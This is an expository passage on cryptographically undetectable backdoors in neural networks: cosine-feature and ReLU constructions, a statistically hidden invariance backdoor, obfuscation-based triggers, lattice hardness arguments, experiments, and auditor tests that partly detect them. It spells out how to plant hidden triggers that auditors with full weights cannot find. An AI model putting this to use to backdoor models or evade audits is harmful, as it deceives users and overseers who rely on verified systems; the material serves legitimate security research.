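Here $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Each entry of $g_i$ is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The phase $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the $w_i$ are the trained output weights. The bank's classifier approves the loan if the sum is positive and refuses it if the sum is negative. Because of the factor $2\pi$, each cosine repeats whenever $\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i$ grows by 1.

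### Shifting every cosine by half a period

A cosine changes sign when its argument moves by half a period, and also when it moves by one and a half periods, or seven and a half. The attacker chooses a secret vector $s$, the backdoor key, and then draws the vectors $g_i$ so that every $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds $s$ to the input. If $\langle g_i, s\rangle = k_i + \tfrac12$ for a whole number $k_i$, then

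$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x+s\rangle + b_i)\big) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i) + 2\pi k_i + \pi\big) = -\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big).$$

All the features change sign, so their weighted sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

For example, take the input $x = (0.4, 0.2)$, the key $s = (2, 1)$ and three features:

| $g_i$ | $b_i$ | $w_i$ | $\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i$ | Cosine for $x$ | $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ | Cosine for $x+s$ |
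|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.309 | 0.5 | −0.309 |
| (−1, 0.5) | 0.3 | −1 | 0.0 | 1.000 | −1.5 | −1.000 |
| (0.3, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.809 | 1.5 | 0.809 |

The weighted sum for $x$ is 0.309 − 1 − 0.405 = −1.10, so the bank refuses the loan. For $x + s = (2.4, 1.2)$, the sum is +1.10, so the bank approves it.

The argument does not depend on the output weights, so the flip works with any method of training them. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this includes methods designed to make the output layer robust to small changes in the input. If an honest procedure produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, the attacker could produce one that looks the same but has an adversarial example for every input. No efficient test could then certify that a delivered classifier is robust.

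A small change to the construction has the opposite effect. If every $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is close to a whole number, adding $s$ to an input $x$ shifts each cosine by almost exactly a whole number of periods, so the network gives nearly the same output for $x$ and $x + s$, however far apart they are. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues present the construction in this form.

The key can be sparse, with most of its entries equal to zero. For an input with a million coordinates, it could have 100 non-zero entries and a length of 20, so the trigger would change 100 coordinates by about 2 each. This may not give the key's owner any real power, since Bogdanov and colleagues object that someone without the key can efficiently do better.

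### Why a detector would solve a lattice problem

An honest vector $g_i$ can have any dot product with $s$, but the backdoored vectors lie close to a stack of parallel layers perpendicular to $s$, which is why cryptographers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". An auditor who knew the direction of $s$ could measure each vector along it and see the gaps between the layers. An auditor who didn't would have to search for it, and there are far too many directions to try one by one.

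The difficulty of this search comes from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced. It hides a secret direction $u$, a vector of length 1. Each sample consists of a random bell-curve vector $y$ and the number

$$z = \gamma \langle y, u\rangle + e \pmod 1,$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor, $e$ is a little random noise and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. With $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\gamma = 5$, the vector $y = (0.5, 0.3)$ gives 5 × 0.54 = 2.7, so $z$ is 0.7 plus noise. The task is to tell such samples from pairs in which $z$ is simply a random number between 0 and 1. If someone keeps only the vectors whose $z$ is close to one half, they get the layers that the backdoor needs, with $s = \gamma u$.

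Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice. The result holds when $\gamma$ is at least $2\sqrt n$ in $n$ dimensions, and it also covers the pancakes. The proof left open whether CLWE is still hard if quantum computers can solve lattice problems but ordinary computers can't. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022) settled this in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* by showing that CLWE is at least as hard as ordinary learning with errors. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) notes that their result also covers the pancakes.

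The proof that the backdoor is undetectable shows that an efficient detector could be used to solve the pancake problem, and with it the lattice problems. Suppose someone has such a detector and wants to know whether a batch of vectors came from the plain bell curve or from the layered distribution. They put the vectors into the first layer of a network, draw random phases, train the output layer on the bank's data and run the detector on the result. The network has exactly the distribution of an honest one if the vectors are plain, and exactly the distribution of Snoogle's if they are layered. The detector can therefore tell the two kinds of vectors apart with the same advantage it has in telling the two kinds of network apart.

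A backdoor can be hidden even from an auditor who has the weights, the training data and all the random numbers that Snoogle claims to have used. Training honestly on the bank's own data doesn't protect against it either, because the program never changes the first layer after filling it. The auditor would also have to check where the random numbers came from.

The guarantee is only as strong as the lattice problem is hard to solve, and that problem has roughly as many dimensions as the key has non-zero entries. An attacker who uses fewer entries to make the trigger smaller also makes the key easier to find.

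### Why tests of variance miss the layers

The spectral method of Tran and colleagues looks for a direction in which the data vary unusually. It finds nothing in the vectors $g_i$, because the layers hardly change the variance. Suppose the vectors could only take the values ±0.5, ±1.5, ±2.5 and so on along the secret direction, with probabilities proportional to the height of the bell curve at each value. This distribution looks nothing like a smooth bell curve, but its variance differs from 1 by less than one part in a million. The layers in the actual construction are much closer together, so the difference is even smaller.

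Bruna and colleagues found an algorithm that solves CLWE by measuring variances, but its running time grows exponentially with $\gamma^2$, which is at least four times the number of dimensions. They also proved that no efficient method can find the layers using only averages over samples.

The noise $e$ is essential because without it, Bruna and colleagues can recover the secret direction efficiently. The attacker therefore has to give the layers some thickness, so each cosine flips only approximately. If each $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is within $\tau$ of its ideal value and the output weights form a vector of length 1, the errors in the final sum add up to at most roughly $\sqrt m\,\tau$. An input whose score is closer to zero than that might not flip.

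### One triggered input gives away the key

Snoogle always adds the same vector, $s$. If the bank learns both a client's original application and the altered one, it can subtract one from the other to get $s$, and can then trigger the backdoor on any application. It can also use $s$ to detect the backdoor. In an honestly trained network, each $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ has only about a 2% chance of lying within 0.01 of a whole number plus one half, so chance could not plausibly explain all 1,200 features doing so.

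The signature backdoor has the opposite properties. It is non-replicable but visible in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

### The second construction: a direction of extra variance

Goldwasser and colleagues' other construction uses ReLU neurons. The network has one hidden layer of random weights, averages the neurons' activations and compares the average with a threshold $t$:

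$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(-t + \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle g_i, x\rangle)\right).$$

Only the threshold depends on the training data. The attacker chooses a secret direction $\nu$ of length 1 with $k$ non-zero entries, and draws the vectors $g_i$ so that their variance is $1 + \theta$ along $\nu$ and 1 in every perpendicular direction. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple $\lambda\nu$ of this direction to the input, which makes the dot products $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ vary more. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the larger positive ones raise the average activation.

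If the dot products have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average activation is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4σ. An input of length 1 has σ = 1 and an average of 0.40. With θ = 1 and λ = 2, the variance rises to about 1 + 4 × 2 = 9, so σ = 3 and the average is 1.20. If the average exceeds the threshold, the classifier outputs "approve". The backdoor can only turn refusals into approvals.

However, the key adds little. Moving the input the same distance in almost any other direction would raise the variance to 1 + 4 = 5 and the average to 0.89, also well above the 0.40 of ordinary inputs. The extra variance from the key can make the average at most $\sqrt{1+\theta}$ times as large as such a move would. The honest network is also a poor classifier, because the proof assumes inputs of length 1, and these all produce nearly the same average. Goldwasser and colleagues give only a proof sketch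 and say they did not try to optimise the construction.

### Sparse principal component analysis and planted cliques

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In the detection version of *sparse* principal component analysis, the task is to decide whether $m$ vectors vary equally in all directions or vary more along a hidden direction with few non-zero entries. An auditor who inspects the ReLU network's first layer faces this problem.

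The ordinary method fails because, with as many vectors as coordinates, chance alone gives even a sample with no backdoor some direction whose measured variance is close to 4. The planted direction has a variance of at most 2, because θ is at most 1, so it does not stand out. An auditor could instead check every possible set of $k$ coordinates, but there are far too many.

The belief that no efficient method exists rests on the planted clique conjecture. In a network of a million people, let a coin toss for each pair decide whether they are friends. A clique is a group in which everyone is friends with everyone else, and the largest one in such a network has only a few dozen members. If someone secretly picked 200 people and made them all friends, exhaustive search would reveal the change but take far too long. Counting each person's friends would not reveal it, because each member of the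 group gains only about 100 friends, while chance alone makes these counts vary with a standard deviation of 500. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether a network of $n$ people contains a planted clique much smaller than $\sqrt n$. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a proof by Brennan and Bresler that links sparse principal component analysis to this problem.

But an auditor can still do slightly better than guessing. Planting the clique adds about 10,000 friendships to a total of some 250 billion. That total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 350,000, so an auditor who flags every above-average total has an advantage of about 0.01. If the clique grows like $n^{0.4}$, the advantage shrinks only like $n^{-0.2}$, so dividing it by ten takes 100,000 times as many people. That is too slow for the advantage to be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

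The network has the same weakness, because an auditor can square all the first-layer weights and add them up, and the planted variance makes this sum slightly larger on average. With as many neurons as input coordinates, the auditor's advantage is about 0.28 for θ = 1, however large the network is. Goldwasser and colleagues' conditions allow a constant θ, but θ has to shrink as the network grows for this advantage to vanish. It cannot shrink faster than every inverse power of the network's size, because the trigger must be longer than about 1/θ and would become impractically large. So this construction can at best make the advantage shrink towards zero, but not as fast as the definition of white-box undetectability requires. Someone who collected many such networks from one supplier could combine the weak signals to judge with confidence whether the supplier plants backdoors.

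### From theorem to working code

Van Harskamp implemented both constructions in 2025 on a toy task, deciding whether a point in the plane lies inside a circle. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs with 2,000 points each.

| Network | Honest network | Backdoored, clean inputs | Backdoored, triggered inputs | Backdoored, random noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features | 99.36% | 99.31% | 6.62% | 50.19% |
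| One-hidden-layer ReLU | 54.62% | 52.83% | 45.30% | 43.38% |

The cosine backdoor reverses nearly every answer, while random noise of similar size only reduces the network's accuracy to chance. The ReLU results are not evidence of a working backdoor, because the network without a backdoor is barely more accurate than chance and random noise does more damage than the trigger. Van Harskamp attributes the poor results to the network's single threshold, which is too limited even for this task.

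With two input coordinates, the backdoor isn't really hidden, because the layers would show up on a scatter plot. Van Harskamp also took a shortcut that would matter in a larger network. Instead of drawing random vectors and discarding those that fall between layers, which is slow, he moved each vector to the nearest layer. With layers one standard deviation apart, this raises the variance along the secret direction from 1 to about 1.08. Placing the layers closer together reduces the excess, but it is still far larger than in the exact distribution, and the proof does not cover this shortcut.

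*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, which used only the standard Python numerical libraries numpy and scipy. In the main experiment, the network had 1,200 features and the inputs had 64 coordinates, ten of which the key changed. The backdoored network was right on 68.8% of clean inputs, compared with 68.4% for a network without the backdoor. Adding the key changed the answer for 86.9% of inputs, while adding a random fake key changed it for 48.9%.

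According to the theorem, nearly every answer should change. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to the thickness of the layers. The proof requires layers thin enough for the classifier's margin, but that margin is unknown before training, so their program used the thickest layers that met the other conditions. With τ = 0.1, the bound on the total error was $\sqrt{1200} \times 0.1$, or about 3.5, which is too large to guarantee that an answer changes. When they reduced τ to 0.001, the key changed 99.8% of answers, and the fake key still did no better than chance.

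Drawing vectors and discarding those that miss the layers is slow because the layers are thin. For keys with 32 or more non-zero entries, filling the first layer would take between 10 million and 100 million attempts. Collins and colleagues therefore derived a method that picks a layer with the correct probability and then a point close to it, so it discards nothing. With this method, the key changed at least 99.9% of answers in all ten settings they tried, which had 64 to 128 input coordinates, 5 to 40 non-zero entries in the key and 600 to 2,400 features.

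Collins and colleagues also ran six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the networks' outputs, and found no significant difference between backdoored and honest networks. This is weak evidence of undetectability. The weight tests measure the overall bell curve and unusual variances, both of which the layers barely affect, and none tests for the secret direction. A key with ten non-zero entries is also far too short for lattice cryptography, and they say the sizes they used should not be taken as secure.

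Their results are better evidence that planting this backdoor requires no special cryptographic software. Using it on real inputs may be harder. The trigger adds a fixed list of fractional numbers to the input, and Collins and colleagues note that the altered input must still make sense. That may be possible for sensor readings, but a loan application has fields such as age and address that cannot take arbitrary values. They also warn that a user who logs inputs might notice the same offset recurring.

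Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept because training most networks also changes the first layer. They left open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive those changes.

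## Can a backdoor be hidden even from unlimited computing power?

Bogdanov and colleagues don't answer that question, because their backdoor also needs a random first layer that training leaves unchanged. But training can change all the later layers, so the network can be deep. The cosine backdoor is hidden only from auditors who cannot solve lattice problems, whereas theirs is statistically undetectable. This means that the distributions of networks with and without the backdoor are so close that even an auditor with white-box access and unlimited computing power does hardly better than guessing.

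### Different inputs, nearly the same output

This backdoor lets the key holder change the input a lot while the output stays almost the same, whereas most backdoors turn a small change in the input into a large change in the output. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the name "invariance-based adversarial examples" for such inputs. They can occur without any attacker, and protecting a classifier against small changes can make it more vulnerable to them. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), one classifier protected in this way agreed with human labellers on only 60% of images altered by an automated attack, and on 12% of those altered by hand.

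This gives the key holder less control than the loan backdoor does. Snoogle could not use it to turn a refusal into an approval, but it could alter an application that the bank would approve and still get the approval. In a system that compares outputs to find matching photographs, a heavily altered picture would still match the original. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a similar method could give stronger control.

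### Three conditions on the network

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of $n$ numbers, by a fixed $m \times n$ matrix $A$ of random bell-curve numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$. Such a matrix compresses data while roughly preserving the distances between the points in any fixed set that is not too large, a result that Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984.
- The later layers together neither stretch nor shrink distances much. If $g$ is the function they compute, then $\alpha\|u-v\| \le \|g(u)-g(v)\| \le \beta\|u-v\|$ for all $u$ and $v$, and $\beta/\alpha$ is called the distortion. ReLU breaks this condition because it turns all negative totals into the same zero. "Leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a small factor such as 0.01, satisfies it. None of these layers may compress.
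- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels. If fractions were allowed, anyone could find two inputs with exactly the same output, since $Ax = 0$ has more unknowns than equations.

### Drawing the key before the matrix

The backdoor key is a list $z$ of $n$ entries, each +1 or −1. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds $z$ to the input $x$. The first layer then computes $A(x+z) = Ax + Az$. If $Az$ is tiny, this is almost the same as $Ax$, and the later layers cannot magnify the difference much. For a bigger change, the attacker can add a multiple of $z$.

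Finding such a $z$ for a given matrix is hard, so the attacker starts with $z$, tossing a coin for each entry, and then draws the rows of $A$ to suit it. The simplest method is to draw random rows and keep only those whose dot product with $z$ is at most $\kappa\sqrt n$ in size, for some tiny number $\kappa$. An ordinary row's dot product is around $\sqrt n$, so this would discard nearly everything. Bogdanov and colleagues instead draw the dot product $b$ first, from the part of the bell curve within the allowed range, and then draw a row that has it. One way to do this is to draw an ordinary random row $g$ and correct it:

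$$a = g - \frac{\langle g, z\rangle - b}{n}\, z.$$

For example, let $z = (1, -1, -1, 1)$, $g = (0.9, 0.2, -0.5, 0.4)$ and $b = 0.04$. The dot product of $g$ and $z$ is 1.6, so the correction subtracts (1.6 − 0.04)/4 = 0.39 times $z$. The new row is (0.51, 0.59, −0.11, 0.01), and its dot product with $z$ is 0.04. With four entries the correction is large, but in a row of a million entries it would typically change each entry by about 0.001.

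### Why the matrix still looks random

An auditor with unlimited computing power could find $z$ by trying all $2^n$ lists of signs. But finding it would not prove that the matrix has a backdoor, because honest matrices also have such lists when $\kappa$ is not much smaller than $2^{-n/m}$. An honest matrix has on average $2^n q^m$ of them, where $q \approx 0.8\kappa$ is the probability that a given list satisfies the condition for one row.

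However, the sampler produces matrices with many solutions slightly too often, because the attacker could have started from any solution $z$. The probability of drawing a matrix $A$ is its probability in honest training multiplied by its number of solutions, $N(A)$, and divided by the average number of solutions. Suppose there were two possible matrices, equally likely in honest training, with 90 and 110 solutions. The sampler would produce them 45% and 55% of the time. The total variation distance, which is the largest advantage any auditor can have, would be 0.05, so the best auditor would be right 52.5% of the time.

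The main task in the proof is therefore to show that $N(A)$ varies little from one matrix to another. Up to constant factors, and a term that vanishes quickly as $m$ grows, Bogdanov and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N^2]}{\mathbb{E}[N]^2} \lesssim 1 + \frac{m}{n}\log\frac{n}{m}.$$

The ratio would be exactly 1 if every matrix had the same number of solutions. In similar cryptographic schemes, the symmetry of modular arithmetic keeps the number constant or nearly so. Neural networks work with ordinary numbers, so similar inputs have similar outputs, which makes the number of solutions vary more. Most of the variation comes from pairs of sign lists that are almost perpendicular, because there are an enormous number of these pairs, even though each is only weakly correlated. The bound implies that the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

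### Why others cannot find the key

Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, studied how hard it is to find $z$ given only $A$. Solutions exist down to $\kappa \approx 2^{-n/m}$, but the best efficient algorithms reach only about $\sqrt{m/n}$. They proved that an efficient algorithm that did substantially better on random matrices could be used to find short vectors in any lattice.

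Their proof starts with an arbitrary lattice, described by a set of basis vectors. They draw random vectors from a bell curve so wide that the vectors' positions relative to the lattice look uniformly random, which produces a random matrix. If an algorithm finds a good list of signs for this matrix, combining the vectors with those signs gives a point very close to a lattice point. A small correction then gives a lattice vector shorter than the basis vectors. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) also studies whole numbers from a limited range in place of signs. This case matters here because someone without the key may compare any two inputs, and the difference between them need not consist of +1s and −1s.

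The cosine construction relies on the hardness of lattice problems to hide the backdoor, whereas this construction relies on it only to stop people without the key from finding equally good pairs of inputs. A fast method for solving lattice problems would not make the backdoored network any easier to detect, but it might remove the key holder's advantage.

No efficient method for solving learning with errors is known. In April 2024 Chen announced an efficient quantum algorithm for it, then withdrew the claim the same month because of a bug. *Beyond LWE* (2026) reports that a repair proposed in 2025 depends on extra assumptions, and that another researcher has published a rebuttal of earlier versions. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) solves a related problem with an algorithm found mainly by an AI model, but the algorithm needs more quantum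 states than the known conversion from learning with errors can supply. *Solving the Shortest Vector Problem in $2^{0.6039n}$ Time via Mid-point Hessian* (2026) improves on earlier proven running times for finding a lattice's shortest vector exactly, but its method would still take about $2^{604}$ steps in 1,000 dimensions.

### How much is the key worth?

Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor as

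$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{smallest output difference an efficient outsider can achieve}}{\text{largest output difference the key holder gets}}.$$

The key gives its holder real power only if the strength is above 1. The comparison favours the outsider, who can read all the weights and needs only one pair of different inputs, while the key has to work on every input. The outsider is limited to efficient computation, because with unlimited computing power they could find $z$ by trying every possibility.

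They also object that the cosine backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues has a strength below one, a point they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The backdoor is meant to change the answer with a small change to the input, and an outsider can efficiently do better than the key holder. In the earlier example with three cosines, the key (2, 1) moved the input from (0.4, 0.2) to (2.4, 1.2) and raised the weighted sum from −1.10 to +1.10. Moving the input to (0, 0.4) instead raises the sum to +1.32, and the move is only a fifth as long.

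There is some evidence that this also happens in larger networks. In the tests by Collins and colleagues, random fake keys changed about half of the answers. If attempts are independent, someone who tries five fake keys on an input has about a 97% chance of changing its answer. Collins and colleagues did not look for smaller changes. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one step along the gradient is usually enough to find a small change that reverses the answer. But their networks have random output weights, while the cosine network's are trained. The objection weakens the reason for planting a cosine backdoor but does not affect the proof that it is undetectable. The key holder also still has the convenience of a single fixed change that works on almost every input.

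For their own backdoor, Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and smaller factors, the strength is at least

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta/\alpha}.$$

The table compares a large network with the one they built as a demonstration.

| | $n$ | $m$ | Distance term $\sqrt{m/n}$ | Exponential factor $2^{n/m}$ | $\sqrt{nm}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large example | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 | $2^{1000}$ | about $2^{15}$ |
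| Demonstration | 784 | 256 | 0.57 | 8 | 448 |

In the large example, an auditor with unlimited computing power would be right about 51.5% of the time, if the distance term is taken at face value. Even if thirty layers of leaky ReLU added the maximum distortion of $100^{30}$, or about $2^{199}$, the strength would still be about $2^{786}$. In the demonstration, the distance term would let an auditor be right almost 79% of the time, and the bound on the strength is only 8/448, or about 0.02, even before the distortion is counted. So the theorem guarantees very little at that size.

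The enormous figure for the large example also depends on how precisely the computer stores the weights. The proof allows weights to have as many digits as necessary, whereas the common 32-bit format keeps about seven. If the attacker drew the matrix as described and then rounded it to that format, the entries of $Az$ would be roughly 0.00003, far larger than the theorem's figure. They would still be about a million times smaller than the entries the best known efficient algorithms would achieve, which are around $\sqrt m$, or 32.

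### Clothing images and search attacks

Bogdanov and colleagues built the demonstration with Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing. Each picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The network turns a picture into a vector instead of naming the kind of clothing, because a final layer with only ten outputs would have to compress its input. The researchers froze the first layer, used leaky ReLU, and added a penalty during training to keep the later layers from distorting distances too much.

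A simple classifier using these vectors classified about 89% of the test images correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the conditions leave room for some useful learning, at least on an easy task. Adding $z$ itself would change each pixel by just one grey level, so the researchers added a multiple of it. They first made the images greyer to keep every pixel within the allowed range, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, the vectors of an ankle boot and its altered version were much closer together than those of two different ankle boots. They did not calculate the total variation distance for this network.

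In a separate test, they planted keys in single random matrices with $n = 100$ and tried to find other vectors that $A$ shrinks as much as the keys. One method picked the smallest column of the matrix. The other two methods came from *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*. They ran each of those two 100 times and kept the best result. The table shows the size of $Az$ for the planted key and for the best vector each method found.

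| $m$ | Planted key | Smallest column | "Cool" algorithm | "KernelRound" algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The best search result was roughly 200 to 400 million times larger than the planted one. But these keys shrink far more than the theorem allows. With $m = 10$ and $\kappa$ around $10^{-9}$, the expected number of such keys in an honest matrix is about $10^{-61}$. An auditor with unlimited computing power who found one would know someone had planted it, so these backdoors are statistically detectable. Bogdanov and colleagues think the backdoors may still be computationally undetectable but have not proved it.

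They also tried LLL, a standard method for finding short lattice vectors, which can recover the key if $\kappa$ is small enough. In tests with up to 50 input coordinates and $n = (10/3)m$, it failed whenever $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$. They expect rounding errors to make it fail on larger matrices. Tests of four search methods on small matrices are only limited evidence that the key is hard to find, and the hardness proof adds little here because it requires $n$ to grow much faster than $m$.

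### The trace that remains

Even within the theorem's limits, an efficient auditor can gain a small advantage by summing the squared first-layer weights, the same test that works against the ReLU backdoor. The sum averages $mn$ in an honest network and almost $m$ less in a backdoored one, because each backdoored row has practically no component along $z$. The sum's standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2mn}$.

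In the large example, the average falls by 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 45,000, which gives the auditor an advantage of about 0.009. At the size of the Fashion-MNIST network, the advantage is about 0.16, so the auditor would be right 58% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, as $n$ and $m$ grow, no test can beat this one by more than a logarithmic factor.

But the advantage shrinks only like $\sqrt{m/n}$, so, as with the ReLU backdoor, it is not negligible. Although this backdoor withstands unlimited computing power, it therefore does not meet Goldwasser and colleagues' definition of white-box undetectability. An auditor could combine evidence from several of one supplier's networks, if each has a newly drawn first layer. Separating the averages by three standard deviations would take about 18,000 networks in the large example, but only 55 at the demonstration's size.

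### Proving who trained a model

The same construction could let a developer prove that they trained a model. The developer publishes $z$, and anyone can then check that the model gives nearly the same output on $z$ as on an input of all zeros. Under the lattice assumption, nobody else can efficiently produce such a $z$, even with all the weights. Publishing $z$ reveals the key, so this works only once. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest making the proof reusable with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone knows a secret without revealing it.

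Unlike the watermark by Ngo and colleagues, this one has no separate signature check that a thief could find and delete. But the theorem only rules out forging the proof, so a thief might still be able to erase the watermark. In the large example, adding random noise about 3% as large as the first-layer weights would make $Az$ roughly as large as what anyone could achieve by searching, and the network would probably still work.

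## How far does program obfuscation extend these attacks?

An auditor who reads a network's weights can find the signature check. Program obfuscation, which makes a program hard to understand without changing what it does, could in theory hide such a check in almost any network. But the proof compares the backdoored network with honest networks that are also obfuscated.

### Two programs that compute the same function

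Program A takes a whole number and outputs "yes" if it is even and "no" if it is odd. Program B does the same, except that it always outputs "yes" if the number's square leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. No square leaves that remainder (1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 leave 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1), so the exception never applies and the two programs agree on every input. Anyone who reads the code can still see which program contains the exception.

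An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient algorithm, written $iO$, that turns a program into a scrambled one with the same behaviour. It guarantees that

$$iO(A) \approx iO(B) \quad \text{whenever } |A| = |B| \text{ and } A(x) = B(x) \text{ for every } x,$$

where $|A|$ is the size of the program and ≈ means that the two sides are computationally indistinguishable. If program A is shorter, its author can pad it with instructions that do nothing.

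*Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains that an obfuscator with unlimited time could go through all programs of the given size that compute the same function and output the first in alphabetical order. A and B would then turn into the same program. Doing something similar efficiently is difficult.

The guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation does not cover programs that differ on even one input. A backdoored network differs from the clean one on its triggers, so an attacker who scrambles it needs a further argument to prove that the backdoor is hidden. A scrambled program may also reveal more than its answers. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can hide everything else for all programs, a stronger goal called virtual black-box obfuscation. Goldwasser and Rothblum later showed that an efficient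 indistinguishability obfuscator is the best possible one, according to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026). Roughly, its output leaks no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function.

### What it costs

*Indistinguishability obfuscation*, by Jain, Lin and Sahai, describes how to build such an obfuscator, which they first did in 2021 from well-studied hardness assumptions. Their method is efficient only in the theoretical sense that the computation it needs grows like a fixed power of the program's size. In an earlier line of constructions, a program of size $s$ grew to about $s^{10.92}$, which researchers later reduced to $s^5$. Even at $s^5$, ignoring constant factors, a circuit with 1,000 logic gates would grow to about $10^{15}$.

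Publishing a table of all its answers is enough to obfuscate a program with very few input bits. With 64 input bits, the table would need about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ entries. PSE, a cryptography group at the Ethereum Foundation, hoped to obfuscate a program with 64 input bits in the third quarter of 2026. Its roadmap, *Machina iO*, describes this as the first practical obfuscation "beyond lookup-table scale". The group puts the roadmap at 10% complete. A program that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures would need to take 24,576 input bits.

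PSE's design relies on newer variants of learning with errors, and the group still lists testing them as future work. In November 2026 Anthropic found a quantum attack on some lattice problems. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, so it is not a practical threat. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin said the attack does not affect plain learning with errors, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*.

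### From network to circuit and back

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues assume that an honest supplier trains a network by any method, obfuscates it and delivers the result. Obfuscators work on Boolean circuits, built from "and", "or" and "not" gates, so the supplier first has to convert the network into one. Snoogle, the dishonest supplier of the bank's loan classifier, follows the same procedure but inserts a backdoor before obfuscating the network.

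1. Snoogle trains the network honestly and converts it into a circuit. The circuit reads each input coordinate, a number between 0 and 1, as $k$ binary digits. If the network's output changes at most $L$ times as fast as its input, the rounding changes the output by at most $L/2^k$. With $L = 100$ and $k = 20$, that is about 0.0001.
2. Snoogle adds a check for a trigger hidden in the last few digits of each coordinate. If the trigger leaves the first ten digits alone, it changes each coordinate by less than 0.001.
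3. Snoogle obfuscates the whole circuit.
4. Snoogle turns the scrambled circuit back into a ReLU network. Its building blocks are minimum and maximum gates, which ReLU can compute because $\max(a, b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$.

In the last step, the ReLU network may extract a binary digit incorrectly when the input is very close to a value where that digit flips, because the network's output cannot jump as the digit does. To prevent errors, the network runs the circuit on many slightly shifted copies of the input and outputs the median result. The shifts ensure that it extracts the digits correctly from more than half of the copies.

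### The hidden check and why the proof works

The check uses a pseudorandom generator, an efficient algorithm $G$ that stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long. No efficient algorithm can tell its output from a truly random string. Snoogle picks a secret seed $s^*$ and stores the string $r = G(s^*)$ in the circuit. It reads each input as $x = (w, u, \sigma)$, where $w$ holds the leading digits and $u$ and $\sigma$ are the spaces for a seed and a signature:

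$$\tilde C(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } G(u) = r \text{ and } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } w \\ C(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A small example shows why the generator helps. A generator that stretches two bits to four has four possible seeds, so it can produce at most four of the 16 possible four-bit strings. If Snoogle stored a random four-bit string instead of $G(s^*)$, there would be at least a 75% chance that no seed matched it. With a 128-bit seed, the chance that any seed matches a random string is at most $2^{-128}$. When no seed matches, the check is dead code, like the exception in program B.

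The proof compares three circuits, each scrambled by the obfuscator.

| Circuit before scrambling | Can the backdoor fire? | Why no efficient auditor can tell it from the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Snoogle's circuit, with $r = G(s^*)$ | Yes, with the seed and a signature | The auditor would have to tell the generator's output from a random string |
| The same circuit with a random $r$ | Almost certainly never | Both compute the same function, so the obfuscator hides the difference |
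| The original circuit without a check | No | |

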